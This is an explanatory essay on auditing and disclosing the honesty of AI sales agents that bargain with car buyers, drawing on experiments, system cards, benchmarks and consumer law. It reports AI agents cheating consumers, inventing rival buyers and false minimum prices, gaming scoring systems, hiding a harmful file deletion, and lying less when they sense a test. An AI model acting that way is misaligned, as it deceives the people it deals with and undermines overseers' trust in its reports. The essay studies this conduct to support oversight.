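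Promise-breaking was probably not what won people over, because the personalities differed in other ways and the fair agents were also the most likely to reach an agreement to cooperate. A likelier lesson is that people take advantage of a partner who never retaliates. Participants who faced the cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would return the kindness or exploit it. A dealership that publishes its agent's honesty record should therefore avoid suggesting that the agent also gives in easily on price, since an agent can tell the truth about a car's accident and still refuse a further discount.

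### Stating what the agent is trying to achieve

A buyer learns more from a stated objective than from a label. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied this effect in markets for credence goods, such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs.

Each consumer in these experiments had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 points and fixed either problem, while the cheap one cost 2 points and fixed only the small one. A consumer whose problem was fixed received 10 points minus the price, and a consumer who chose not to see an expert received 1.6 points. When no rule prevented it, an expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

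Human experts could let an AI agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set their prices and choose their treatments. An agent told only to maximize its owner's payoff always cheated consumers by charging 5 points for a treatment that worked half the time. Consumers gained nothing on average and would have done better to stay away. An agent told to maximize the total payoff of both sides charged up to 8 points but generally gave the right treatment, which left the consumer with at least 2 points. A consumer who compared only prices would have chosen the agent that cheated.

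Erlei varied whether experts could choose their agent's objective and whether consumers could see it. These are the results in the market without rules, where efficiency means actual income as a share of the most the group could have earned:

| Agent's objective | Shown to consumers? | Efficiency | Income per consumer | Income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
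| Chosen by the expert | No | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Yes | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose, showing the objective raised efficiency from 0.52 to 0.74, and most of the gain went to consumers. Selfish agents' share of consumers fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share held by agents that maximized the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. The proportion of consumers who entered the market also rose from 66 to 80 percent.

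When every agent was selfish, showing the objective reduced the share of consumers who approached any expert from 70 to 56 percent, and many of those who still approached one switched to human experts who had not delegated. Efficiency hardly changed, but consumers did better. They averaged 2.1 points with the objective shown and 1.2 with it hidden, which was less than the 1.6 they could have had by approaching no expert. Experts lost 0.8 points each, which is a good reason not to expect owners of selfish agents to volunteer the information.

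A dealership's stated objective would be less reliable than those in Erlei's study. The researcher guaranteed that consumers saw the instruction the agent had received, but a car buyer would have to trust the dealership. Erlei's experts also did not know that consumers might see their choice. A dealership that did know could pick a kinder-sounding objective and privately instruct its agent to create urgency.

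Even an accurately stated objective can fail to predict how an agent behaves. Erlei also simulated markets in which the law required experts to fix every problem, and the agent instructed to maximize the total payoff overcharged in 92 percent of cases. Overcharging was consistent with that instruction, because a higher price moves money from the consumer to the expert without changing the total. Similarly, the hatchback's price only divides the surplus, so "get the best result for both sides" gives the agent no reason to prefer $9,500 to $11,900.

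Disclosing an agent's objective is most useful when it tells the buyer whether the agent has a motive to cheat. It is less useful for predicting the price, and unnecessary if another rule already protects the buyer from being cheated. When Erlei made experts in the markets with human consumers liable for fixing the consumer's problem, showing the objective no longer made a significant difference to efficiency or to anyone's income. A dealership that will refund the buyer if the car differs from its description has less need to disclose its agent's objective.

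### Telling people how good the agent is

A record could also include how often the agent wins. GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus against MBA students in PieArena's property case, and a cautious developer might think it fair to warn people about such a result. The limited evidence suggests that this warning could make them bargain worse.

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied how players of the strategy game StarCraft II react when they learn that an AI is superhuman. Disclosure eased some suspicions of cheating, but experienced players took it to mean that the AI was unbeatable. They stopped trying to win and set lesser goals, such as making the game last longer. The evidence is thin, because only 32 people took part and much of the analysis relies on synthetic players generated by a language model. Still, a buyer who reads that a seller's agent beats most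 people might stop bargaining and settle for $11,500 when the agent would have taken $10,500.

The word "AI" can have this effect without any mention of skill. Fu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Shen and Jin in which consumers moved their counteroffers less when they negotiated with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. Schneier (2026), in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes a study in which people who knew they were playing against language models expected them to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Someone who sees only a label has to guess what the agent is like, and may mistake a tough agent for a helpful one or a crude agent for a brilliant one.

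A win rate would not correct those guesses very well, because it mixes the agent's skill with its dishonesty and stubbornness, and the buyer should respond differently to each. If the agent lies, she should check its claims, and if it never makes concessions, she should look for another dealership. If it is just good at haggling, she might ask a friend to help. With a count of false statements, she would at least know which claims to check.

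### Why an honest agent needs more than a label

The earlier example also shows what a label costs an honest dealership. In that example, AI agents that misdescribe 0, 25 or 50 percent of cars are equally common, and each misdescription costs the buyer $2,000. Suppose that human salespeople misdescribe 10 percent of cars, that half of all dealerships use AI agents and half use human salespeople, and that the price again equals what the buyer expects the car to be worth.

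| What the buyer sees | Price with the honest agent | Price with the worst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even whether it is an AI | $11,650 | $11,650 |
| An AI label | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| An AI label and a reliable record | $12,000 | $11,000 |

The label costs the dealership with the honest agent $150 because of what other dealerships' agents do, and it costs the dealership with the worst agent the same amount. Neither can change its price by changing its agent, because the label tells the buyer only that the agent is an AI.

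Jiang and colleagues saw a similar failure among the human candidates in their game. Once icons identified the bots and selectors began to leave, the humans did not compete by returning more, and in the second experiment they returned less. The researchers point out that no candidate could build an individual reputation, so anyone who paid generously would have improved humans' image as a group at their own expense. The honest agent's owner has the same problem under an AI label.

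The buyer in this example is right to trust labeled agents less, and real people sometimes are too. In Erlei's market without rules, 66 percent of consumers approached human experts, but only 44 to 50 percent approached experts they knew to be AI agents. The agents were cheating everybody, while most of the humans were honest. Hiding the label would have protected the agents' owners at the consumers' expense. The label is unfair only to an agent that behaves better than AI agents typically do, and the remedy is to show buyers that it does.

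Some of the penalty does not depend on how people expect the agent to behave. Jiang's selectors avoided bots at first even though they did not expect bots to pay less. Suppose the buyer dislikes haggling with a machine enough to want $200 off. A record might not change that dislike, but it could let the honest agent's dealership charge her $11,800, compared with $11,300 under the label alone.

How she reads the record will depend on how it is displayed. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (2016), people played with a human partner who had one, three or five stars, or no rating, and they weren't told where the stars came from. Compared with unrated partners, they cooperated much less with one-star partners but no more with five-star partners. On eBay, by contrast, the postcard seller's long, good record earned him a higher price, while one or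 two complaints made no clear difference, possibly because his score showed how many customers it was based on and the unexplained stars did not. "No false statements in 400 conversations, counted by an outside auditor" may therefore help an honest agent more than five stars.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown some people an AI negotiator's real record and withheld it from others. Studies of people dealing with other people come fairly close. *The Influence of Trust Score on Cooperative Behavior* (2019) reviews earlier games between people, including one in which reputation information raised cooperation, but notes that some of the scores were artificial rather than computed from real behavior. In *Social Priors* (2026), AI models rather than people saw records of another player's past exchanges. The case that a record would help an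 honest agent with human buyers therefore rests on theory, evidence from marketplaces, and experiments in which people learned from experience.

A research team could fill the gap without much difficulty. It could build four agents to sell the hatchback, two that tell the truth and two that invent rival buyers and hide accidents. In each pair, one agent would lower its price readily and the other would seldom do so. Before the experiment, the team would have each agent complete 400 practice negotiations with people and count its false statements and concessions, so that every record shown in the experiment was true.

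The team would then recruit new buyers, give each a reservation price and pay them according to how well they bought. Every buyer would see the AI label. A random third would see only the label, another third would also see the agent's actual objective, and the rest would also see its honesty record. If prices have a standard deviation of about $600, 250 buyers in each group would give the team an 80 percent chance of detecting a $150 difference in average price between two groups. With three kinds of message and four agents, the experiment would need 12 groups, or 3,000 people. That is slightly fewer than the 3,249 who joined a group in Godazgar's experiment, before exclusions and dropouts.

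The team should measure the car's actual value minus what the buyer paid, not just the price, because a buyer who pays $300 less for a car with a hidden accident has not been helped. It should also count lost deals and ask each buyer afterwards which of the agent's claims she believed. If the record works, buyers should believe honest agents more and dishonest ones less. If they distrust both equally, the record is working only as a general warning.

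The timing of disclosure needs a separate test. Half the buyers could read the record while choosing between two dealerships, and half after they had started to haggle with one. Some buyers in each half could see how often the agent moves on price as well as how often it lies. If theory is right, the extra figure will help buyers who can still go elsewhere and make the others give in sooner to stubborn agents.

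Finally, the team should have people play the dealership owner. They would write the agent's instructions and keep part of its profit, and half of them would know in advance that buyers would see its record. Erlei's experts chose without knowing that anyone might see their choices, so that experiment could not show how owners respond to disclosure. This one could show whether owners make their agents more honest or more stubborn, or look for tricks that the record does not count.

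## Checking what companies publish and what the law requires

Suppose the hatchback buyer tries to look up the dealership's agent before she writes to it. The dealership has not published the agent's record, so she has to rely on what developers report about their models, what outside testers have found, and what the law entitles her to know.

### What developers report

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a page or two on what the model was for, how they had tested it, and where people should not use it. The paper also called for separate results for different groups and conditions, because a good average can hide a failure. For example, a program that recognises smiles might work well overall but badly on older men. A card on bargaining would also need separate results for different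 kinds of negotiation, since some models in PieArena lied far more when price was the only term being negotiated.

Developers of the leading models now publish system cards, which describe the whole system, including its safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Much of a modern card is about catastrophic risks. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes safeguards that stop the public version from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

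Companies do publish results on commerce, mostly from the point of view of the agent's owner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models includes results on Vending-Bench, a test by the startup Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, buys from suppliers and sets prices. The model is scored on how much money it ends up with. It can raise its score by deceiving suppliers, so a high score is evidence that the agent is profitable but doesn't help a supplier decide whether to believe it.

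Some results of such tests are public. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had misled suppliers to get lower prices, and had promised a customer a refund for an expired product and then kept the money. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that, in a test with several agents, the model was more willing than its predecessors to manipulate or deceive the other agents when told to pursue one narrow goal. "Get the highest price" is a narrow goal, so this disclosure may be as useful to a car buyer as anything in a system card. But it only compares the model with earlier ones and doesn't tell her how often the model manipulated or deceived other agents, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

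*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under 37 headings, including honesty, self-serving bias and malicious influence campaigns. None of the headings mentions bargaining, but Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new and may have skipped a test that Anthropic repeated.

OpenAI once published test results closer to what the buyer needs. Its system cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 included MakeMePay, a test in which one model tried to talk another into handing over money. But in April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September, but the addition covers large-scale changes to people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, so inventing a rival buyer for a hatchback falls far below the threshold.

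Even a good honesty score in a card may not describe how the model treats customers, because models increasingly recognise tests. During Anthropic's automated behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model reviewed evidence of what was going on inside the model. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. The card offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior, an omission cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If a model lies less when it suspects a test, its published honesty score will be too high. The dealership's logs of real conversations have much less of this problem, if any.

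### Who reads a system card

System cards mainly serve companies choosing a model and regulators checking on one. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give some of it to firms that build on their models. The dealership's software vendor can therefore expect documents about the model, but the Act gives the car buyer no right to see them.

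A car buyer often can't tell which model's card to read. The chat window may show the dealership's logo and a first name, while the model comes from a developer that neither she nor the salesman has dealt with. The vendor might also use a cheap model for simple questions and a better one for haggling, or replace both next month. She could learn the model's name from proposed agent identifiers, but the card still wouldn't include the dealership's instructions to the model.

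A document about the agent itself would be more useful, but few developers publish one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Only four had formal, agent-specific safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and that there was no evidence of third-party testing for 23.

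Some of the missing tests may exist. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that the researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries and that only 23 percent had responded by publication. But an unpublished test doesn't help someone decide whether to believe an agent. The Index also covers some of the world's best-known agents, and journalists and researchers question their developers about safety. A small firm that sells chat agents to car dealers faces far fewer such questions and probably publishes less.

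Developers of the underlying models do somewhat better, but they haven't improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition introduced new questions and scored several companies for the first time. Disclosure still has major gaps, including what happens after a model's release, which is where a bargaining record would belong.

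### Outside tests of the model

If she does know the model's name, she can check what independent testers have found. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, publishes every result and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent fooled the scoring system, reached its goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat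 Far Less Than Rivals*).

Small differences between the scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, and a dealership could reasonably rule some out on these figures. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

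These rates may not show how honest an agent will be with the car buyer. In most reward hacking, as researchers call this kind of cheating, the agent works against the person who gave it the task. An agent that invents a rival buyer may be doing just what its principal wants. A model could therefore score very well on cheating tests and still deceive customers whenever the dealership profits from it. One of Gray Swan's scenarios does involve harm to others, but the harm came from a careless deletion, which is very different from a calculated lie about price. An agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

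The tracker's benchmark on dark patterns, or manipulative tactics, is closer to her concern. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7 percent on it. The tracker could add a haggling benchmark with a simulated buyer, a known reservation price and a count of false claims. Researchers have already built most of the parts for their own experiments, so the main obstacle is probably that nobody has asked for it. Car buyers, unlike developers and business customers, don't pay for evaluations.

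She can't get around the problem by asking the agent how honest it is. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Public complaints are another outside record. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated about 20 percent as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate how often they misbehave. It also misses any misbehavior that nobody noticed, such as an agent inventing a rival buyer.

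### What the law would tell her

In Europe, the law most likely to cover the dealership's chat is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people to tell them clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. This isn't required where the AI's presence would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms have a lower ceiling.

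Article 50 protects both buyers and sellers. If the salespeople in Salt Lake City who haggled with CarEdge's agent for four hours had worked in Europe, they would have been entitled to know that they were dealing with an AI.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and encourage a sale. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under the law. A dealership that says nothing might also escape liability, because a prosecutor would have to show that it meant to deceive. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in commerce closes much of that gap, because it applies whenever a reasonable consumer might mistake the chatbot for a person, whatever the business intended.

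These laws give the buyer only the AI label, which tends to count against honest agents as well as dishonest ones.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires businesses that use a consumer's personal data to set an individual price by algorithm to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. EU consumer law has required a similar notice for online sales since 2022.

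If the dealership's software looked up the buyer's browsing history and raised its opening price from $12,400 to $12,900, she would learn from the New York notice that it had used her data, but not which data or whether the price had gone up or down. It is less clear whether the law applies if the agent starts everyone at $12,900 and lowers its price more slowly for people whose messages sound urgent. It arguably does, because the messages can be linked to her and an algorithm chose the final price. But the drafters were evidently thinking of displayed prices, and a notice that appeared after an hour of haggling would be of little use. The act also exempts some financial institutions, which may include dealers that lend money.

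Ordinary law on misrepresentation covers more of the buyer's worries. If a seller makes a false statement of an important fact and the buyer relies on it, the buyer may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages. Inventing a rival bidder can count as such a statement. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue if the offer was fictitious. An Oklahoma appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1976 about a house buyer who was told of a made-up competing purchaser.

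The dealership probably can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but American judges are unlikely to be much more lenient with a car dealer.

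Opinions are usually safe from such claims, so a buyer could do little about an agent that called an inflated price "fair". Courts also tend to be more forgiving when negotiators exaggerate how far they will go, because everyone is supposed to know that people do this.

The larger difficulty is that a legal right to compensation doesn't help someone who never learns about the lie. Suppose the made-up rival costs each buyer $250, as in the trial described earlier, and the agent uses it on 60 of 400 customers. Those 60 lose a total of $15,000, but none has an obvious reason to suspect anything. A customer who did suspect the lie would need the dealership's internal messages to prove it, and few lawyers would seek them over a $250 loss. A regulator or class-action lawyers could find the total worth pursuing, but they would first need a reason to look.

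| Law | What it gives the hatchback buyer | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that she is writing to an AI | Which model it is, and that it invented rivals in 60 of 400 conversations |
| California's bot law | The same notice, if hiding the bot would be part of a deception | The same |
| New York's pricing law | Notice that an algorithm used her data to set the price | Which data it used, and whether she is paying more |
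| Misrepresentation law | A possible refund or damages if the agent lied about a fact | Whether it lied |

The law has gone further in addressing the dealership's habit of adding $600 in fees at signing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a rule against deceptive pricing by car dealers, but a federal court struck it down on procedural grounds in January 2025. California then passed its own version, in force since October 2026. Dealers there must give the car's total price early, and buyers of most used cars have three days to return them. A buyer in California should therefore have less need for a record of hidden fees. Legislators could write that rule because a total price is easy to define and anyone can check it against the final bill. The law already effectively bans made-up rivals, but enforcing that ban requires evidence from inside the conversations.

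### What companies promise the other side

Developers' own rules sometimes go further than the law. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids fraud and requires businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI. These rules apply to a dealership that builds its agent on Claude, wherever its customers live. A buyer can complain about a violation, but she can't enforce the policy because she has no contract with Anthropic.

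Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of intended values and behavior published in January 2026, also covers how the model should treat a counterpart. In its negotiation example, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. The constitution also rules out even white lies. This is stricter than the convention among lawyers, who may ordinarily bluff about what settlement their client would accept. In principle, a dealership's agent running on Claude could refuse to discuss its $9,000 limit but couldn't claim that the limit was $11,000.

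Claude models have violated their constitution in simulated negotiations. One of them, Opus 4.7, gave a false minimum price even though it was released after the constitution. Researchers had put the models under pressure to win, but a dealership using them would do the same.

Anthropic apparently considers how agents should bargain an open question. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome for both sides. The report, relayed in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic is also working on norms for negotiations between models, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report of the same story. It is weighing how often an agent should check with its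 user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid.

The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander likens to a power of attorney. The document seems meant to settle what the user authorised, but it could also help the counterpart if she were allowed to read it. If a dealership signed the instruction "tell the truth about the car and about other buyers", that would show its objective more reliably than marketing text, because the dealership would have trouble denying the instruction later. However, it might not want to show her the line about the lowest acceptable price.

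An experiment that Anthropic ran in September 2026 gives some idea of how much owners gain from a hard-nosed agent. Agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees in six offices. Half were told to be ruthless, and the rest were told to help everyone else, as well as their own user, get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus improved results by six times as much. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their own users' lists so that every agent could get one. A colleague might be happy with that, but a dealership would object if its agent's generosity lost it $500 a car.

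Lawyers are an awkward model for an agent that looks after both sides, because they have no general duty to seek a fair result for an opponent. But their duty of truthfulness would suit a car-selling agent. The dealership could still pursue the highest price, and the buyer could believe what the agent told her about the accident history, the fees and the other customer. An agent that also tried to arrange a fair price would have to decide what was fair, even though the dealership hadn't asked for a fair price.

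Lawyers have a strong reason to honor their duty because breaking it can end their careers. State bars investigate complaints, and many publish the results, so the other party in a negotiation can search for a lawyer's name and see any public discipline. An AI agent has no license to lose. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

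Both of those would mainly protect the client. Brokers are also listed in BrokerCheck, a free public database of customer disputes and disciplinary actions. Like a bar's register, it leaves out ordinary conversations, but a stranger can use it without the broker's permission. A car buyer could look up an agent this way only if the agent kept the same identity from customer to customer.

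## Building a record that a stranger can rely on

A lasting identity helps the buyer only if it has reliable figures attached. The auditor, marketplace or regulator that compiles those figures for the dealership's agent must first decide what to count.

### Defining the measures

Four measures cover most of what a counterpart might want to know:

| Measure | Formula | Confidential data the auditor needs |
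|---|---|---|
| False statement rate | Conversations with at least one false statement of fact ÷ conversations audited | Inspection reports, fee lists, enquiries from other buyers |
| Promises kept | Promises kept ÷ (promises that fell due − promises the customer released) | Final bills and service records |
| Average share of surplus taken | Average of (price − seller's reservation price) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price) | Both reservation prices |
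| Broken-off rate | Bargains that failed although a deal was possible ÷ all bargains in which a deal was possible | Both reservation prices |

The auditor should define a false statement narrowly enough that two readers would usually agree on which statements qualify. A workable definition is a statement about the car, the fees or another buyer that the dealership's own files contradict. For example, "One previous owner" counts if the title lists three, but "This is a fair price" doesn't, and neither does refusing to name a reservation price.

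*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar line in an inventory of 17 bargaining tactics. It classes exaggerating one's alternatives as misrepresentation and hiding one's bottom line as withholding. When 741 Americans rated the tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7, withholding averaged 5.1 and misrepresentation 3.7. Leaving withholding out of the count therefore fits the common view that it is the lesser offense.

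The formula counts conversations because counting statements can make a dishonest agent look honest. If an agent tells every customer 50 true things and then invents a rival buyer, only about 2 percent of its statements are false, but it has deceived every customer.

An AI judge can do the first reading. *Loyal Agents* (2026) sampled 500 replies from each model, had a judge flag false or misleading statements, and then had people check the flags. This saves a lot of reading, but people who check only the flags never see the lies that the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 400 conversations and human readers confirm 12, which suggests a rate of 3 percent. If the readers then check a random quarter of the 380 unflagged conversations and find lies in 2, they should expect about 8 such conversations in all 380. The better estimate is therefore 20 in 400, or 5 percent.

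Only the person to whom an agent made a promise should be able to release the agent from it, regardless of anyone's rank. If the agent promises a buyer to hold the hatchback until Saturday and she writes on Thursday that she has bought another car, the agent can sell it on Friday without breaking the promise. But if the agent sells it on Friday because the sales manager said to forget the promise, the promise is broken. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues for the same rule. In its simulated workplace, larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the person they had made them to had released them. The auditor should also count a promise as broken when the agent meant it but the dealership refused to honor it, since the customer loses just as much.

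The two remaining measures depend on reservation prices, which the dealership won't want to publish and has a reason to misreport to the auditor. If the dealership sells the hatchback for $10,800 and its reservation price was $9,000, the agent took 60 percent of the $3,000 surplus. If it says afterwards that its reservation price was $10,400, the agent seems to have taken only 25 percent.

A cryptographic commitment prevents the dealership from later changing the reservation price it reports. Before the conversation, the dealership runs its reservation price and a long random number through a standard function and sends the auditor the result, a short fingerprint. The auditor can't work out the price from the fingerprint, and the random number stops anyone from finding it by trying every plausible figure. After the sale, the dealership gives the auditor the price and the random number in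 confidence, and the auditor checks that they produce the same fingerprint. The auditor then publishes only the average across many sales.

The auditor may eventually be unnecessary. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) outlines how an agent could prove that private facts satisfy a policy without revealing them, but this method is still a proof of concept. Neither method stops a dealership from committing to a false figure, so the auditor should compare some of the committed prices with wholesalers' offers for the same cars.

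The buyer's reservation price is harder to get, because real customers have no reason to reveal it and may not know it. The auditor can recruit test buyers and assign each a reservation price, as researchers do. Test buyers are also the best way to measure the broken-off rate, because the dealership's own count of customers who left would include people who were only browsing or could never have afforded the car.

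Even an average can reveal the dealership's reservation price. Suppose the record shows that the agent usually takes 60 percent of the surplus, and the buyer, who would pay $12,000, sees the price settling at $10,800. She can solve 10,800 − *r* = 0.6 × (12,000 − *r*) and get a reservation price, *r*, of $9,000. Her estimate would be rough because the agent's share varies from sale to sale. Publishing this average also gives the dealership a reason to make its agent more stubborn, so both bargaining measures are better suited to market-wide averages or comparison sites than to a notice that the buyer reads while haggling.

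### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the auditor reads 100 conversations and finds no false statements. The agent may still make them, because a clean sample can be luck.

Let *q* be the share of all the agent's conversations that contain a false statement. A conversation picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, the auditor looks for the value of *q* at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

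(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. It takes about 300 clean conversations to rule out a rate of 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

The rule assumes that the auditor catches every lie and that the conversations are a random sample. If the auditor catches only 80 percent of lies, the chance of finding one in a conversation is 0.8*q*, and ruling out a 1 percent rate takes 375 clean conversations. Three hundred conversations from quiet weekday mornings are weak evidence of how the agent behaves on a Saturday when the dealership is behind on its monthly target.

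If the auditor does find false statements, say in 6 of 400 conversations, the measured rate is 1.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.2 percent. The difference between 6 and 8 in 400 is therefore too small to justify choosing one agent over another. To reliably distinguish an agent with a true rate of 1 percent from one with a true rate of 3 percent, an auditor would need more than 750 conversations with each. But an agent with 60 in 400 is clearly worse than one with 6 or 8, since its true rate is very unlikely to be below 11 percent.

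Reading this much is affordable. If each of 400 conversations takes ten minutes to read and the reader costs $60 an hour, the audit costs $4,000. Spread over 200 car sales, that is $20 a car, far less than the $250 a car that the middling dealership in the earlier example stood to gain by disclosing.

Time is a bigger problem than money. A dealership that has 100 serious negotiations a month needs three months to reach 300, and by then its vendor may have changed the model. Ten dealerships using exactly the same agent could reach 300 in nine days by pooling their negotiations. But the pooled figure would be misleading for any dealership that had rewritten the agent's instructions.

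### When old conversations stop counting

Suppose the agent made no false statements in 380 conversations before an update, but made them in 3 of the 20 conversations since. The combined rate is under 1 percent, but the updated agent's rate so far is 15 percent. The auditor should therefore give every combination of model, instructions and connected software its own version number, and start a new count whenever one of them changes in a way that could affect honesty. A new model, further training, or a new instruction about urgency, fees or other buyers always qualifies, but a change in opening hours doesn't.

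The marketplace should write these rules before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a dealership will call an update minor to keep a good record and major to discard a bad one. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) borrows the same approach from older institutions, in which officials apply a rule stated in advance to independently attested facts and cannot accept an earlier attestation in place of a current one.

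Old results can still appear beside the new ones. "Current version: 0 of 40. Previous version: 6 of 400" is more useful than either figure alone, because 40 clean conversations are compatible with a true rate of 7 percent. The auditor could also send both versions the same simulated enquiries. If the new version does much worse, buyers should know at once, but if it does equally well, the auditor still has to check real conversations.

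An agent's conduct can change even when nobody alters its software. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues described earlier, agents misinformed the other side, pressed it with unsupported urgency or raised terms outside the negotiation in 2.6 percent of runs. That share rose to 5.5 percent when the agents had a simulated user to consult. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Another said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000.

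Negotiations with a user lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to go wrong, but length accounted for only about a third of the increase. The rate was 3.7 percent even when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Most of the extra misconduct consisted of inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation, which may have come from confusion rather than strategy. The extra misconduct didn't earn the agents any more money.

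The dealership's agent might work alone at night and check with a sales manager during the day. An auditor who read only the night conversations could then underestimate how often it misleads daytime customers. No standard correction would fix this, because the models reacted so differently to a simulated manager. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 3.4 to 12.9 percent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 1.4 to 0.4 percent, which could be chance. Real managers may also have different effects. The auditor should sample both settings and report them separately if they differ.

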